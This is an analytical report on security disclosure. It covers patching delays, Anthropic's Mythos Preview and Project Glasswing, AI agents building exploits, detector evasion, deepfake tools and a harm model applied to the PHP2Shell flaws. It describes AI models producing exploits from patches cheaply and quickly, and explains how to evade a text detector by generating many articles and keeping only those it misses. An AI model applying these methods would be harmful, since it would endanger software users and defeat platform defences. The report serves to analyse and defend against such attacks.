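Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes an annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, so its data predate Mythos. It also tracks how quickly organisations patch flaws that attackers have already used, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists in a public catalogue. CyberScoop reports that, across more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%. Presumably the 43-day median covers only the flaws they finished patching, and the rest took longer.

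*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days. Abbasi writes for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. The two medians seem to measure different things. Qualys counts every copy of a flaw separately, while Verizon's figure appears to be the time until an organisation has fixed every copy. A company could patch most of its laptops within nine days and still have a forgotten server unpatched on day 43. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine, so the longer figure is probably the better guide to when an organisation is safe.

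In the Qualys data, 35% of copies were still vulnerable 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million copies, had no prospect of a fix soon. The number of copies defenders had to deal with grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years, and Abbasi doesn't think defenders slowed down. The growth in workload is a plausible explanation for the delays. Abbasi concludes that organisations need automated patching, though Qualys sells security software and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

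These figures may overstate how quickly defenders usually patch, because every flaw in CISA's catalogue is urgent. Organisations would probably take longer to patch a flaw that a researcher had just found and nobody had yet used. In 2025 they patched only 12% of vulnerable copies before CISA listed the flaw.

Turning a published patch into an exploit used to be slow, specialised work, and the delay gave defenders time, as The Decoder notes in *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how quickly AI models can do this work. The Stack reports in *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* that Mythos Preview produced exploits for 18 of 21 patched Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes, for less than $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14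 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks. Anthropic tested its own model, which most attackers could not use at the time, and a working exploit is only one part of a successful break-in. Still, the study suggests that defenders can no longer count on having weeks to install a patch before an exploit exists.

This changes what a private warning can achieve. Suppose a maintainer takes 14 days to write a patch, and the median organisation then takes 43 days to install it everywhere:

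| | Exploit takes a month to build | Exploit takes a day to build |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer receives private report | day 0 | day 0 |
| Patch comes out | day 14 | day 14 |
| Attackers can use the flaw | day 44 | day 15 |
| Median organisation finishes patching | day 57 | day 57 |
| Days exposed | 13 | 42 |

Even if capable attackers would have needed years to find this flaw themselves, they can learn it from the patch on day 14. The private warning keeps the flaw secret while the patch is being written, but for hardly any of the time organisations take to install it. Writing the patch in one day instead of 14 would help against an attacker who found the flaw independently, but not against those who learn it from the patch, because the median organisation would still be exposed to them for 42 days. To reduce that exposure, organisations have to install patches faster or have other protections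 in place, such as the multi-factor login and detailed logging that Anthropic recommends because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

The problem mostly disappears when the defender runs the software on its own machines. A company that hosts a website or chatbot can change it once, and every user has the new version. Some attacks on AI may have no equivalent of the four-line repair, so the patching figures are best read as describing cases where a fix exists and somebody can install it.

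### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is probably the largest test so far of whether an AI company can give defenders a useful head start. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 because it expected models similar to Mythos Preview to spread soon, and it promised participants up to $100 million of free use of the model. Mythos Preview had already found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It had also found one in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

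In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including water, power and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that the slow part of security work was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws.

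These figures come from Anthropic, which gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed. It had a good reason to withhold most of the details, because publishing them before the patches had spread would have endangered users, but outsiders can't check the claims without them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches, and that there was "something fishy about the data" that he didn't understand.

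#### Mozilla and the volunteers

The best result for defenders came from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with another Claude model. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* notes that Mozilla had reported the fixes before Anthropic did.

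Projects that relied on Anthropic's reports did much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It pointed out that most reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. But it said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that had already been patched, which were probably the quick ones. If the other 455 took months, the true average would be far higher.

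Firefox is open-source too, so the availability of the code can't explain the difference. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code and used the model themselves, so they could decide which findings mattered and put the fixes into the next release. A volunteer gets a report from a stranger about code she maintains in her spare time, and has to work out whether the flaw is real before she can start fixing it.

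Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable, publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. Some of these flaws may also have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that having people ready to make repairs matters more than having the best model for finding flaws.

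#### The November dispute

By November, seven months after the launch, Anthropic's public figures for open-source software looked like this:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
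| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings, which lists only 217 as fixed. Patrick Garrity at VulnCheck compared this with the 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure". The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Garrity also questioned how serious the flaws were. In September he had looked at findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

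Infosecurity Magazine (2026) asked Anthropic to comment on the criticism but had received no answer by the time it published. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a small German site, offered a partial defence. The ledger covers only the open-source findings that Anthropic handles itself. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software with Mythos and quietly patches it, nothing appears there. KIberblick also pointed to the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, nearly three times the ledger's figure. (It isn't clear why the two differ by so much.)

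Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. Anthropic sells the models, VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws in open-source projects. KIberblick says it checked all 120 of its findings before reporting them to maintainers, and that 80% now have fixes. That is a much better rate than Anthropic's, though on a tiny scale.

Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 629, or about 12%, had a known patch. This is a fairer measure than VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which is misleading because most of those findings are candidates that no outside firm has reviewed and no maintainer has heard of. Some of the reports were recent, and the 3,225 sent to maintainers without an outside check may include false alarms, but 12% is still low after months in which other developers were catching up with Mythos.

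Maintainers also get no head start from a flaw that has not yet been reported to them. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through that review. Some of the rest were duplicates or had already been reported, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws were still waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

Anthropic can shorten the queue by sending unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them, but the maintainers then have to check them. Of 34 such reports published by the curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche"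 of reports from all sources, KIberblick says. Overloaded defenders may therefore give up the secrecy that a head start depends on.

In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching (TNW (2026)). It has also decided to cut its disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The economic model of deadlines described earlier assumed that a company could work faster by spending more. Volunteers with no spare hours can't do that, so a shorter deadline may only expose their users sooner unless somebody also supplies patches or staff.

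Other AI companies are adding to the workload. In October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel and obtained 948 working exploits that give an ordinary account full control of a machine. The run took ten days and cost about $1.2 million. In that time, other contributors patched just over 100 flaws of this kind (Hackaday). OpenAI says it is submitting patches along with its reports, which should help, but the kernel's developers still have to review them.

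Glasswing clearly helped some defenders, and Mozilla is the best example. It is much harder to say whether the project as a whole gave defenders enough time, because outsiders can't count the partners' own fixes, which matter most. Attack data can't settle the question yet either. The small number of attacks on flaws credited to Anthropic could mean that the head start worked or, as VulnCheck argues, that the danger was exaggerated.

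### Attacks without a patch

All the flaws so far had a repair, even if people were slow to write or install it. The flaw behind Matt Blaze's attack on master-key locks had no cheap repair. Such a lock opens when the key lifts every pin to an accepted height. Each pin has two accepted heights, one for the door's own key and one for the master key. Someone with an ordinary key to one door can therefore work out the master key one pin at a time. With six pins and ten possible heights, that takes at most 54 tries, while guessing every height at once could take up to a million.

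A locksmith can remove the weakness by removing the second heights, but then the master key stops working. A hotel that relies on a master key would have to give its cleaners and caretakers a ring of keys or buy a different system.

Even an owner willing to pay for this would find it slow. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that people would have to update these systems by hand, all over the world. If Blaze had privately warned the lockmakers a year in advance, they could have changed the locks they were about to sell, but almost none of those already in doors. The warning would have been more useful to the owner of a building with something worth stealing, who could have replaced just a few important locks.

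Voice impersonation has the same two problems. People trust a familiar voice because it is nearly always a good guide to who is calling, and they would lose something useful if they stopped. The change also can't be made centrally, the way a software company can update millions of computers overnight. Each person has to learn the new habit, and some will forget it when a caller sounds upset or in a hurry. Shevlane and Dafoe note that even getting people to choose safe passwords is hard, though computer-security experts have urged it for decades.

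Whether a precaution is worth taking also depends on how often it turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose a company's finance staff receive 2,000 genuine telephone requests for every fake one, and calling back to check takes five minutes. They would spend about 167 hours on callbacks to catch one fraud. That is worth it if the fraud would have cost the company $200,000, but not if it would have cost $500. The company can avoid most of the work by checking only large payments. A family has no equally simple rule for deciding which calls from a daughter to check.

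The best defence against a fake voice may have little to do with voices. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made spoof telephone calls. Anthropic doesn't say whether the calls used a synthetic voice, but a bank can stop a suspicious payment without knowing that. It can do this by changing its own procedures, without asking customers to change their habits. This works because the fraud has to pass through a bank, so it doesn't protect against someone who uses a fake voice to humiliate a person or to get a secret out of them.

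Machine-written text is even harder to defend against, because often there is no payment to stop. A false story does its damage when people read it, so to prevent this a platform has to recognise the text as false or machine-written before they do.

### Why detectors wear out

Publishing a text generator can help defenders build a detector, as people who publish one often say, but an attacker who has the detector can use it to choose what to publish. Suppose he generates 20,000 fake articles and runs them through a detector that catches 95% of machine-written text. He discards the 19,000 it catches and publishes the other 1,000. A platform using the same detector will catch none of them. He had to generate 20 articles for each one he could use, but generating text takes little compute.

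The Grover team's filtering experiment, described above, was an early example. Training the detector on many of the articles that had got through improved it again, and Shevlane and Dafoe compare this training to a vaccine. But an attacker who gets the improved detector can filter against it too. The attacker needs some computing for each round, while the defender has to collect enough of the new articles to retrain the detector, and by then people have read them.

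Detectors can still be useful. If a platform keeps its detector private, an attacker has to guess what it catches, perhaps by posting articles and seeing which ones disappear, which takes time and exposes the attacker's accounts. But as with DNA screening, anyone who relies on a detector should plan to replace it eventually.

False alarms are a problem for voice detectors, as they were for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. If a telephone network carries 100 million calls a day and a voice detector flags one genuine call in a thousand, the detector will interrupt 100,000 genuine conversations a day. A bank could run the same detector only on calls in which someone asks for a large transfer, which would produce far fewer false alarms and wouldn't require anyone to monitor private calls.

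### Who would do what, and by when

A researcher who wants to publish so that defenders can prepare should be able to name a defender, an action, and a date by which that defender could finish. "Society will adapt" fails this test because nobody in particular has to do anything. Applied to the cases above, with rough guesses for the times, the test gives these answers:

| Attack | Defender | Action | Likely time |
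|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Firefox | Mozilla | Fix the code and release a new version | Weeks |
| Linux flaw, before the patch arrives | Server administrator | Switch off multipath TCP | Hours, once warned |
| Working out a master key | Each building's owner | Replace the locks | Years |
| Fake voice asking a company for money | Its finance department | Call back before large payments | Weeks |
| Fake voice calling a relative | Every family | Agree on a way to check | Unknown |
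| Machine-written propaganda | Each platform | Detect and remove it | No lasting fix |

The researcher then has to compare the last column with the time capable attackers are likely to need. A defence that takes weeks is good enough if attackers are six months away, but not if they are three days away. She should also ask the defender, who may know of obstacles she doesn't. Anthropic's reports went to people with a clear job to do, but many of them had no time to do it.

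Often, only some defenders will be able to use the time. Banks could act on a private warning about a new voice-cloning method long before families have any protection. If the researcher published the method, families would face more attackers and still have no reliable defense.

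## What publication adds for low-capability attackers

Nobody can say in advance how many extra attackers a new voice-cloning method would create. For software flaws, antivirus companies at least have data on attacks from before and after a flaw becomes public. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras describe a study they first presented in 2012, which used such data from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's antivirus software.

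They looked for flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. They took a public list of known flaws, looked up the viruses and worms that exploited each one, and used Symantec's detection records to identify the exact files involved. They then searched for those files in a log of about 300 million different programs that users had downloaded since February 2008, including malicious ones that no antivirus product recognised at the time. If a file appeared in the log before the flaw became public, attackers had probably been using the flaw in secret.

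The search found 18 such flaws, and the secret attacks on 11 of them were previously unknown. The secret period lasted 312 days on average and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. Attackers mostly used these flaws sparingly, and attacks on 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Some of that increase probably came from attackers who already had the flaw. Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation* quotes the explanation that early use is narrow because anyone who has spent heavily on a secret flaw avoids large campaigns that antivirus companies would notice. Once the flaw is public, those attackers lose that reason for restraint and may as well hit as many machines as they can before the patch spreads. The study also compared downloads before disclosure with antivirus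 detections afterwards, which aren't quite the same measure. Attackers had already found all 18 flaws worth using, so the increase for an ordinary flaw would usually be smaller.

Bilge and Dumitras note that supporters of full disclosure expect it to increase attacks, and that people disagree about whether faster patching justifies the increase.

### What published code adds

The study can't separate the effect of an announcement from the effect of published exploit code. The researchers could date public code for only four of the 18 flaws, and in all four cases the code appeared within a day of the disclosure.

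Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, a 2021 report, comes closer. Kenna, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the Cyentia Institute to analyse almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, along with patching records from nearly 500 organisations. Every flaw in the set was public, so comparing those with and without exploit code gives a rough idea of what the code adds to the bare announcement. The second column below follows from the report's totals:

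| | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code public | 6.5% | 20% |
| No known public code | 93.5% | 2.6% |

Attackers were about eight times as likely to use a flaw if code for exploiting it was public. Among the flaws they used, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations.

These ratios surely overstate the effect of the code. People write exploits for flaws that look useful, such as those in popular products, and attackers would have favoured the same flaws anyway. Kenna Security says it ruled out every other possible explanation for its timing results, but it tested only three, and this shared preference for useful flaws wasn't one of them.

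The results on timing matter most for the full-disclosure argument. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier relative to the patch's release. Part of that shift may only reflect late patches, since attackers working at the same speed will appear two months earlier if the patch arrives two months later. There was no sign that early code made defenders faster. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, against 53 days when the patch came first, and security companies were also slower to release the signatures that detect an attack. A supporter of full disclosure could still argue that the threat of publication makes companies careful in general, which a comparison between individual flaws wouldn't detect.

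About two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public exploit code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* notes that many attacks don't need any, such as those that work by typing database commands into a web form. Many attacks on chatbots don't need code either, since the whole attack may be a paragraph of text. For attacks like these, publishing a good description amounts to publishing the exploit.

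### Who uses the code

In 2023 the security company Trustwave reported on six months of data from honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. One imitated a Fortinet product that controls access to company networks. Fortinet had patched a critical flaw in the product that February, and researchers released exploit code the following week. Attacks on the decoy began six days later. According to SC Magazine, every attacker used a modified version of the public code, and some changed little except the address of the server that would control the hacked machines.

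In the experiment, 95% of the exploit attempts came from three botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under common control (Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*). A botnet's operators need some organisation and technical skill, even if they copy their exploits. They still count as low-capability attackers here if they would not have found the flaw themselves. Such a group can do more damage than a highly skilled hacker with one target, because it already has thousands of machines to attack from.

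An older study, *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007), looked for traces of Metasploit, a free program that packages ready-made exploits, in four years of data from about 50 honeypot sites. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier expected its use to build up and then tail off as word spread among novice attackers, or script kiddies. Instead, attacks with a new exploit peaked about a day after its release and had almost stopped a day or two later. They concluded that a limited number of determined people were systematically trying each new exploit.

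The early peak is partly a product of the study's method, which kept only traces whose busiest day fell within five days of the release. A honeypot also mainly catches people who scan the internet at random, so it would rarely record a teenager attacking his own school. The study is decent evidence that organised groups pick up published tools immediately, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that amateurs don't use them later.

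Capable attackers read publications too. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a paper on security research into language-processing systems, cites the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. As with the React2Shell attacks, that speed doesn't show who the attackers were. The paper also counts posting research in an open-access venue as public disclosure, which seems right.

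### Most published flaws are never attacked

All these studies cover flaws that somebody attacked, and such flaws are rare. Attackers used "barely 1%" of the flaws disclosed in 2025, according to VulnCheck (2026). In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) sampled more than 170,000 flaws published since January 2024 and found that about 1% had known attacks within three months and fewer than 5% had public exploit code.

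*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck recorded the first known attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 for every 100 flaws published, though many of the 495 were older. That ratio implies that about 35,000 flaws were published in that period. Attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, or about 0.6% of that total. In the great majority of cases, then, publishing a flaw seems to help no attackers, at least in the first month.

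Attackers may be getting faster. The median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the number of newly published flaws had grown by 45% in six months, which alone would lower the median. The number of flaws attacked within a month of publication had hardly changed since 2024.

For 23% of the 495, the first attack came on or before the day of publication (about 29% in 2025, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*). Publication can't have enabled those first attacks, although it may have helped others who copied them.

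Project Glasswing is close to a natural experiment. Mosk finds that the large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms that could not get the model. If each disclosure helped attackers, the number of attacked flaws should have grown too, but it did not change significantly relative to other large firms outside China. However, large firms usually publish a flaw together with its patch, and attackers had only a few months to respond. The counts are also small; in one comparison, attackers used 59 of the American firms' flaws within three months. The result is reassuring about well-run disclosure by companies like Microsoft, but much less so about researchers who publish unpatched flaws.

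Counts of attacked flaws also depend on the definition of an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) at first listed 458 flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure, but only 86 after it stopped recording the publication of exploit code as an attack.

The 1% figure also doesn't apply to every flaw. In Kenna's data, the rate was 20% for flaws with public exploit code. Even at 1%, the average harm can be large. If 99 publications cause no harm and the hundredth leads to $50 million of damage, the average is $500,000 per publication.

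Nobody seems to publish a comparable count for AI research. Garrity lists 28 flaws in AI products that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, but most of those products are tools for building and running AI systems, and the flaws appear to be ordinary software ones. This is a guess, but most papers on attacking AI models probably don't give anyone a usable attack either, since many of the attacks work only in a laboratory.

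### Slammer

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to another, was a rare case of a published flaw leading to major damage. In July 2002 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its database software, SQL Server 2000. David Litchfield, who had found the flaw, presented it at a security conference that summer and published code to demonstrate it. In January 2003 somebody released Slammer, which used his code as a template. It infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, and generated so much traffic that some banks' cash machines stopped working and airlines canceled flights.

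For six months, defenders had known about the flaw and had a patch. Many hadn't installed it because they didn't know they needed to. Other companies' programs had a version of the database built in, so people could be running it without having chosen to. The patch was also awkward to install, and even Microsoft had unpatched machines on its own network.

Slammer is weaker evidence about unskilled attackers than people sometimes assume. Whoever wrote it had the skill to fit a working worm into 376 bytes, and could probably have managed without Litchfield's code. The code may have saved the author some time. Without it, the worm might have come later, or the author might have decided it wasn't worth the effort, but the machines would still have been vulnerable.

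### Face-swapping and image generators

The low rate of attacks on software flaws is a poor guide to how often people will misuse tools that anyone can use against another person. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Within a few months another user released FakeApp, a program for making such videos without writing any code. A state intelligence agency could have built such a program itself, and much of the early concern was about faked speeches by politicians.

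Released image generators allowed the same kind of abuse on a larger scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, found almost 35,000 variants of these generators on model-sharing websites, each adjusted to depict one particular real person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the variants, 96% depicted women, and the targets ranged from international celebrities to Instagram users with small followings. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

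Two releases made this possible. A company or research group first published the weights of a general image generator, which had been expensive to train. Hobbyists then published the variants, so a person who wanted fake pictures of a particular woman didn't even need to spend the 15 minutes. The Goldilocks zone here includes people with no technical skill. They also have different targets from the attackers in the head-start argument, such as spy agencies. A former boyfriend might want fake pictures of a woman with a few thousand followers, while spy agencies have little interest in her.

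The download figures don't measure harm directly. One person can download many variants, and some pictures will be harmless or never shared. Some of these users would also have found a website to make the images if nobody had released the weights. But releasing the weights removes the control a company has over a hosted model. The early warning didn't help the victims much, because a woman who learns that such tools exist has no patch to install and can't easily take down every photograph of herself.

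### When an AI agent can write the exploit

Authors who worry about low-capability attackers often publish the idea behind an attack but withhold the code. This works if those attackers can't write the code themselves. AI agents weaken that protection because they can write the code for someone who can't.

Early tests of how well AI agents could exploit software flaws gave very different results. *FORGE* (2026) cites one in which agents based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 publicly known flaws after reading their descriptions, and another in which the best system exploited 13% of 40 critical flaws in web applications. Both samples are small, and the two sets of flaws may have differed a lot in difficulty.

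More recent models have been given harder tests. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 real flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. The flaws included some in the Linux kernel and in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. In another test, by a US government body, Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the attack goals, GPT-5.5 41%, and GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models at the time, 21%. An attacker who has to use a weaker model can therefore do much less, but can still exploit some flaws.

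Agents are also cheap to run. *NICE* (2026) describes an agent that starts with only a flaw's reference number, reads the public information about it, sets up a vulnerable copy of the software and tries to break in. It ran on an inexpensive DeepSeek model, with a limit of 90 minutes and $2 per flaw, and cost $0.73 on average. At that rate, someone could attempt all of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026 for about $26,000. That wouldn't buy 35,000 working exploits, because the agent sometimes failed and it used public exploit code when it was available, but an attacker who can afford thousands of failed attempts doesn't need a high success rate.

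Withholding code also doesn't keep it secret if attackers can reconstruct it from other published clues. Mythos Preview used patches to build exploits for most of the Microsoft flaws in Anthropic's test, and Madhavapeddy's agents sometimes needed only a hint.

Garrity's figures for the number of flaws attacked soon after publication were flat in early 2026. They should have risen if agents were already enabling large numbers of new attackers. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before, according to CIO Dive. AI-generated code accounted for a large part of the increase, but much of it didn't work, which is probably part of the reason the figures were flat. The models have improved since then. The developers of the best public models also try to block their use for attacks, which probably stops more amateurs than professionals. Another likely reason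 is that writing the exploit often wasn't what held attackers back. They still have to find vulnerable targets, get past other defences, and make money from the break-in without being caught. Agents can help with several of these steps too, so the flat figures for early 2026 are only mildly reassuring about 2027.

In AI research, withholding code may soon protect very little, but withholding weights should help for longer. An AI agent that reads a paper on voice cloning may well be able to write the training program, but it can't supply the recordings or pay for the computing. This protection disappears once somebody releases a general model that needs only slight adjustment, as happened with image generators. An author therefore has to consider what is already public as well as what she plans to add.

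Before publishing, a researcher can test roughly what a reader with no programming skill could do with her paper by giving a good AI agent a draft, without her code, and asking it to reproduce the attack. If the agent succeeds in an afternoon, withholding the code will protect almost nobody, and she has to decide whether to publish the description. If it fails, the code is still worth withholding, though perhaps only until the next generation of models.

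## Weighing the three, with the PHP flaws of 2026 as a test

Suppose a researcher has estimated how soon capable attackers will find her result, how long defenders need, and how much harm low-capability attackers would do with it. Some of these estimates may favor publishing and others withholding, so she needs a way to combine them. The simple model below, invented for this report, is one way to do that. Its harm figures are made up.

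### The model

While every target is unprotected, capable attackers who have the flaw do harm at a rate of c a month, and low-capability attackers at a rate of l. Defenders need E months to build a fix, and a target then waits τ months on average to get it. If each exposed target is equally likely to install the fix in any month, the share still exposed t months after its release is e^(−t/τ). Adding up that share over time gives τ, so attackers do as much harm while the fix spreads as they would in τ months with every target exposed.

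If the researcher publishes at once, both groups attack from the first day until the fix has spread. The expected harm is

(c + l)(E + τ)

If she withholds the result, only capable attackers can do harm, and only after finding it themselves. Let λ be their monthly rate of rediscovery, so that the average wait is 1/λ months and the chance that they have the flaw by month t is 1 − e^(−λt). Over a horizon of H months, the expected harm is

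c[H − (1 − e^(−λH))/λ]

If she tells defenders first and publishes when the fix is ready, capable attackers have to find the flaw alone during the E months of building. Everyone can attack while the fix spreads:

c[E − (1 − e^(−λE))/λ] + (c + l)τ

The formulas for publishing at once and for telling defenders first assume that H is much longer than τ. The table uses c = 10, l = 30, E = 1 and H = 24. Its last column stops the sums at 24 months, when about a third of the targets would still be exposed.

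| | Spread 2 months, rediscovery 6 months | Spread 2 months, rediscovery 60 months | Spread 20 months, rediscovery 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 120 | 120 | 587 |
| Withhold | 181 | 42 | 181 |
| Tell defenders first | 81 | 80 | 547 |

People who argue from a head start usually assume the conditions in the first column, where publishing does beat withholding. It no longer does if rediscovery takes five years. Nor does it if the fix spreads slowly, even though capable attackers arrive as soon as they do in the first column.

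With a two-month spread, publishing beats withholding if rediscovery takes less than about 15 months on average. Telling defenders first beats withholding if it takes less than about 27 months. The published rediscovery rates for software flaws mostly imply longer waits than both limits, but they date from before AI systems could search for flaws.

The harm from low-capability attackers matters just as much. In the first column, publishing beats withholding until l reaches about 50, or five times the harm that capable attackers do. Telling defenders first beats withholding until l reaches about 80.

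The 42 in the middle column makes withholding look better than it is, because the sum stops after two years while the flaw is still there. After about 34 months, withholding does worse than telling defenders first. Over five years, its total would be 221, which is worse than publishing. Someone who withholds a result because rediscovery is slow therefore still needs a plan for getting the flaw fixed.

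### Why the private warning wins, and when it doesn't

Telling defenders first always beats publishing at once in this model. The difference between the two is

lE + c(1 − e^(−λE))/λ

and both terms are positive whatever the numbers. In the first column they come to 30 and about 9. Low-capability attackers lose the whole month in which defenders are building the fix. Capable attackers lose most of it, because they have only a 15% chance of finding the flaw within that month.

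This result assumes that defenders build the same fix in the same time either way. Publicity may speed them up. If it shortened the three months of building and spreading the fix to less than two, publishing at once would do less harm. Publishing at once can also do less harm when a company ignores private reports. If public pressure would produce a fix in one month, telling the company first becomes the worse choice once the company takes more than about eight and a half months to produce one in private.

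The private month achieves nothing if no single organisation can build the fix and each target has to work out its own defence after publication. The total is then 121, slightly worse than publishing at once.

If a private warning leaks on the first day, its advantage is lost, but the total only returns to 120 unless the leak goes unnoticed.

### What the model omits

The model's most serious omission is irreversible harm. It adds up the harm from each month as if the damage could be repaired later, which is tolerable for website break-ins but not for a smallpox outbreak. When the worst outcome is permanent, the chance that it ever happens matters more than the average monthly harm. This greatly increases both the value of an early warning that leads to a defence in time and the danger of publishing if it doesn't.

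The model also assumes that low-capability attackers can use a publication on the day it appears, but they often have to wait for a tool. It gives capable attackers a constant rate of rediscovery, although the release of a new AI model can raise that rate for everyone at once. It covers one flaw at a time, so it can't represent attackers who switch to another, and it leaves out defenders who might find the flaw themselves. It also leaves out harm caused by the defence, such as shutting a website down for a day. Several of these omissions mattered in October 2026, when an embargo on two flaws in PHP broke down shortly before its planned end.

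### A weakness known since 2024

About 70% of websites run on PHP, including every site that uses WordPress. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains the first. When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps straight to its clean-up code, even if it was halfway through building a piece of data. The clean-up code treats the unfinished data as complete, and an attacker who controls the leftover bytes can exploit the mistake. In the second flaw, which is similar, some internal data remains accessible after the memory that held it is freed, and a later request uses it.

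A developer working for the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024 while fixing problems found by an outside audit. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, a Japanese article summarising the Foundation's post-mortem, says that nobody then knew of a way to attack it, so clearer problems took priority. The possible repairs also changed the core of the language, and might have broken existing programs or made sites easier to knock offline. The security team wanted its developers to agree on a repair, but they couldn't.

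The Foundation later called this a "structural failure". Its executive director is its only full-time employee and works with 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. The team was also busy with other reports, publishing 15 flaws from July 2026 and dealing with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

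The developers made the repair their top priority when somebody privately showed them a working attack. An earlier, vague warning hadn't persuaded them to act. Publicity in 2024 might have forced a decision, as a supporter of full disclosure could argue, but patient attackers would also have learned where to look once better AI models arrived.

### From discovery to patch

Calif, a Californian security company, began auditing PHP with help from OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026, and had found the flaws and built exploits by early August. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) dates the first report to PHP to 1 August, but the Foundation's account dates it to 11 August, so 1 August may be the date of discovery. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, found the flaws on 19 August.

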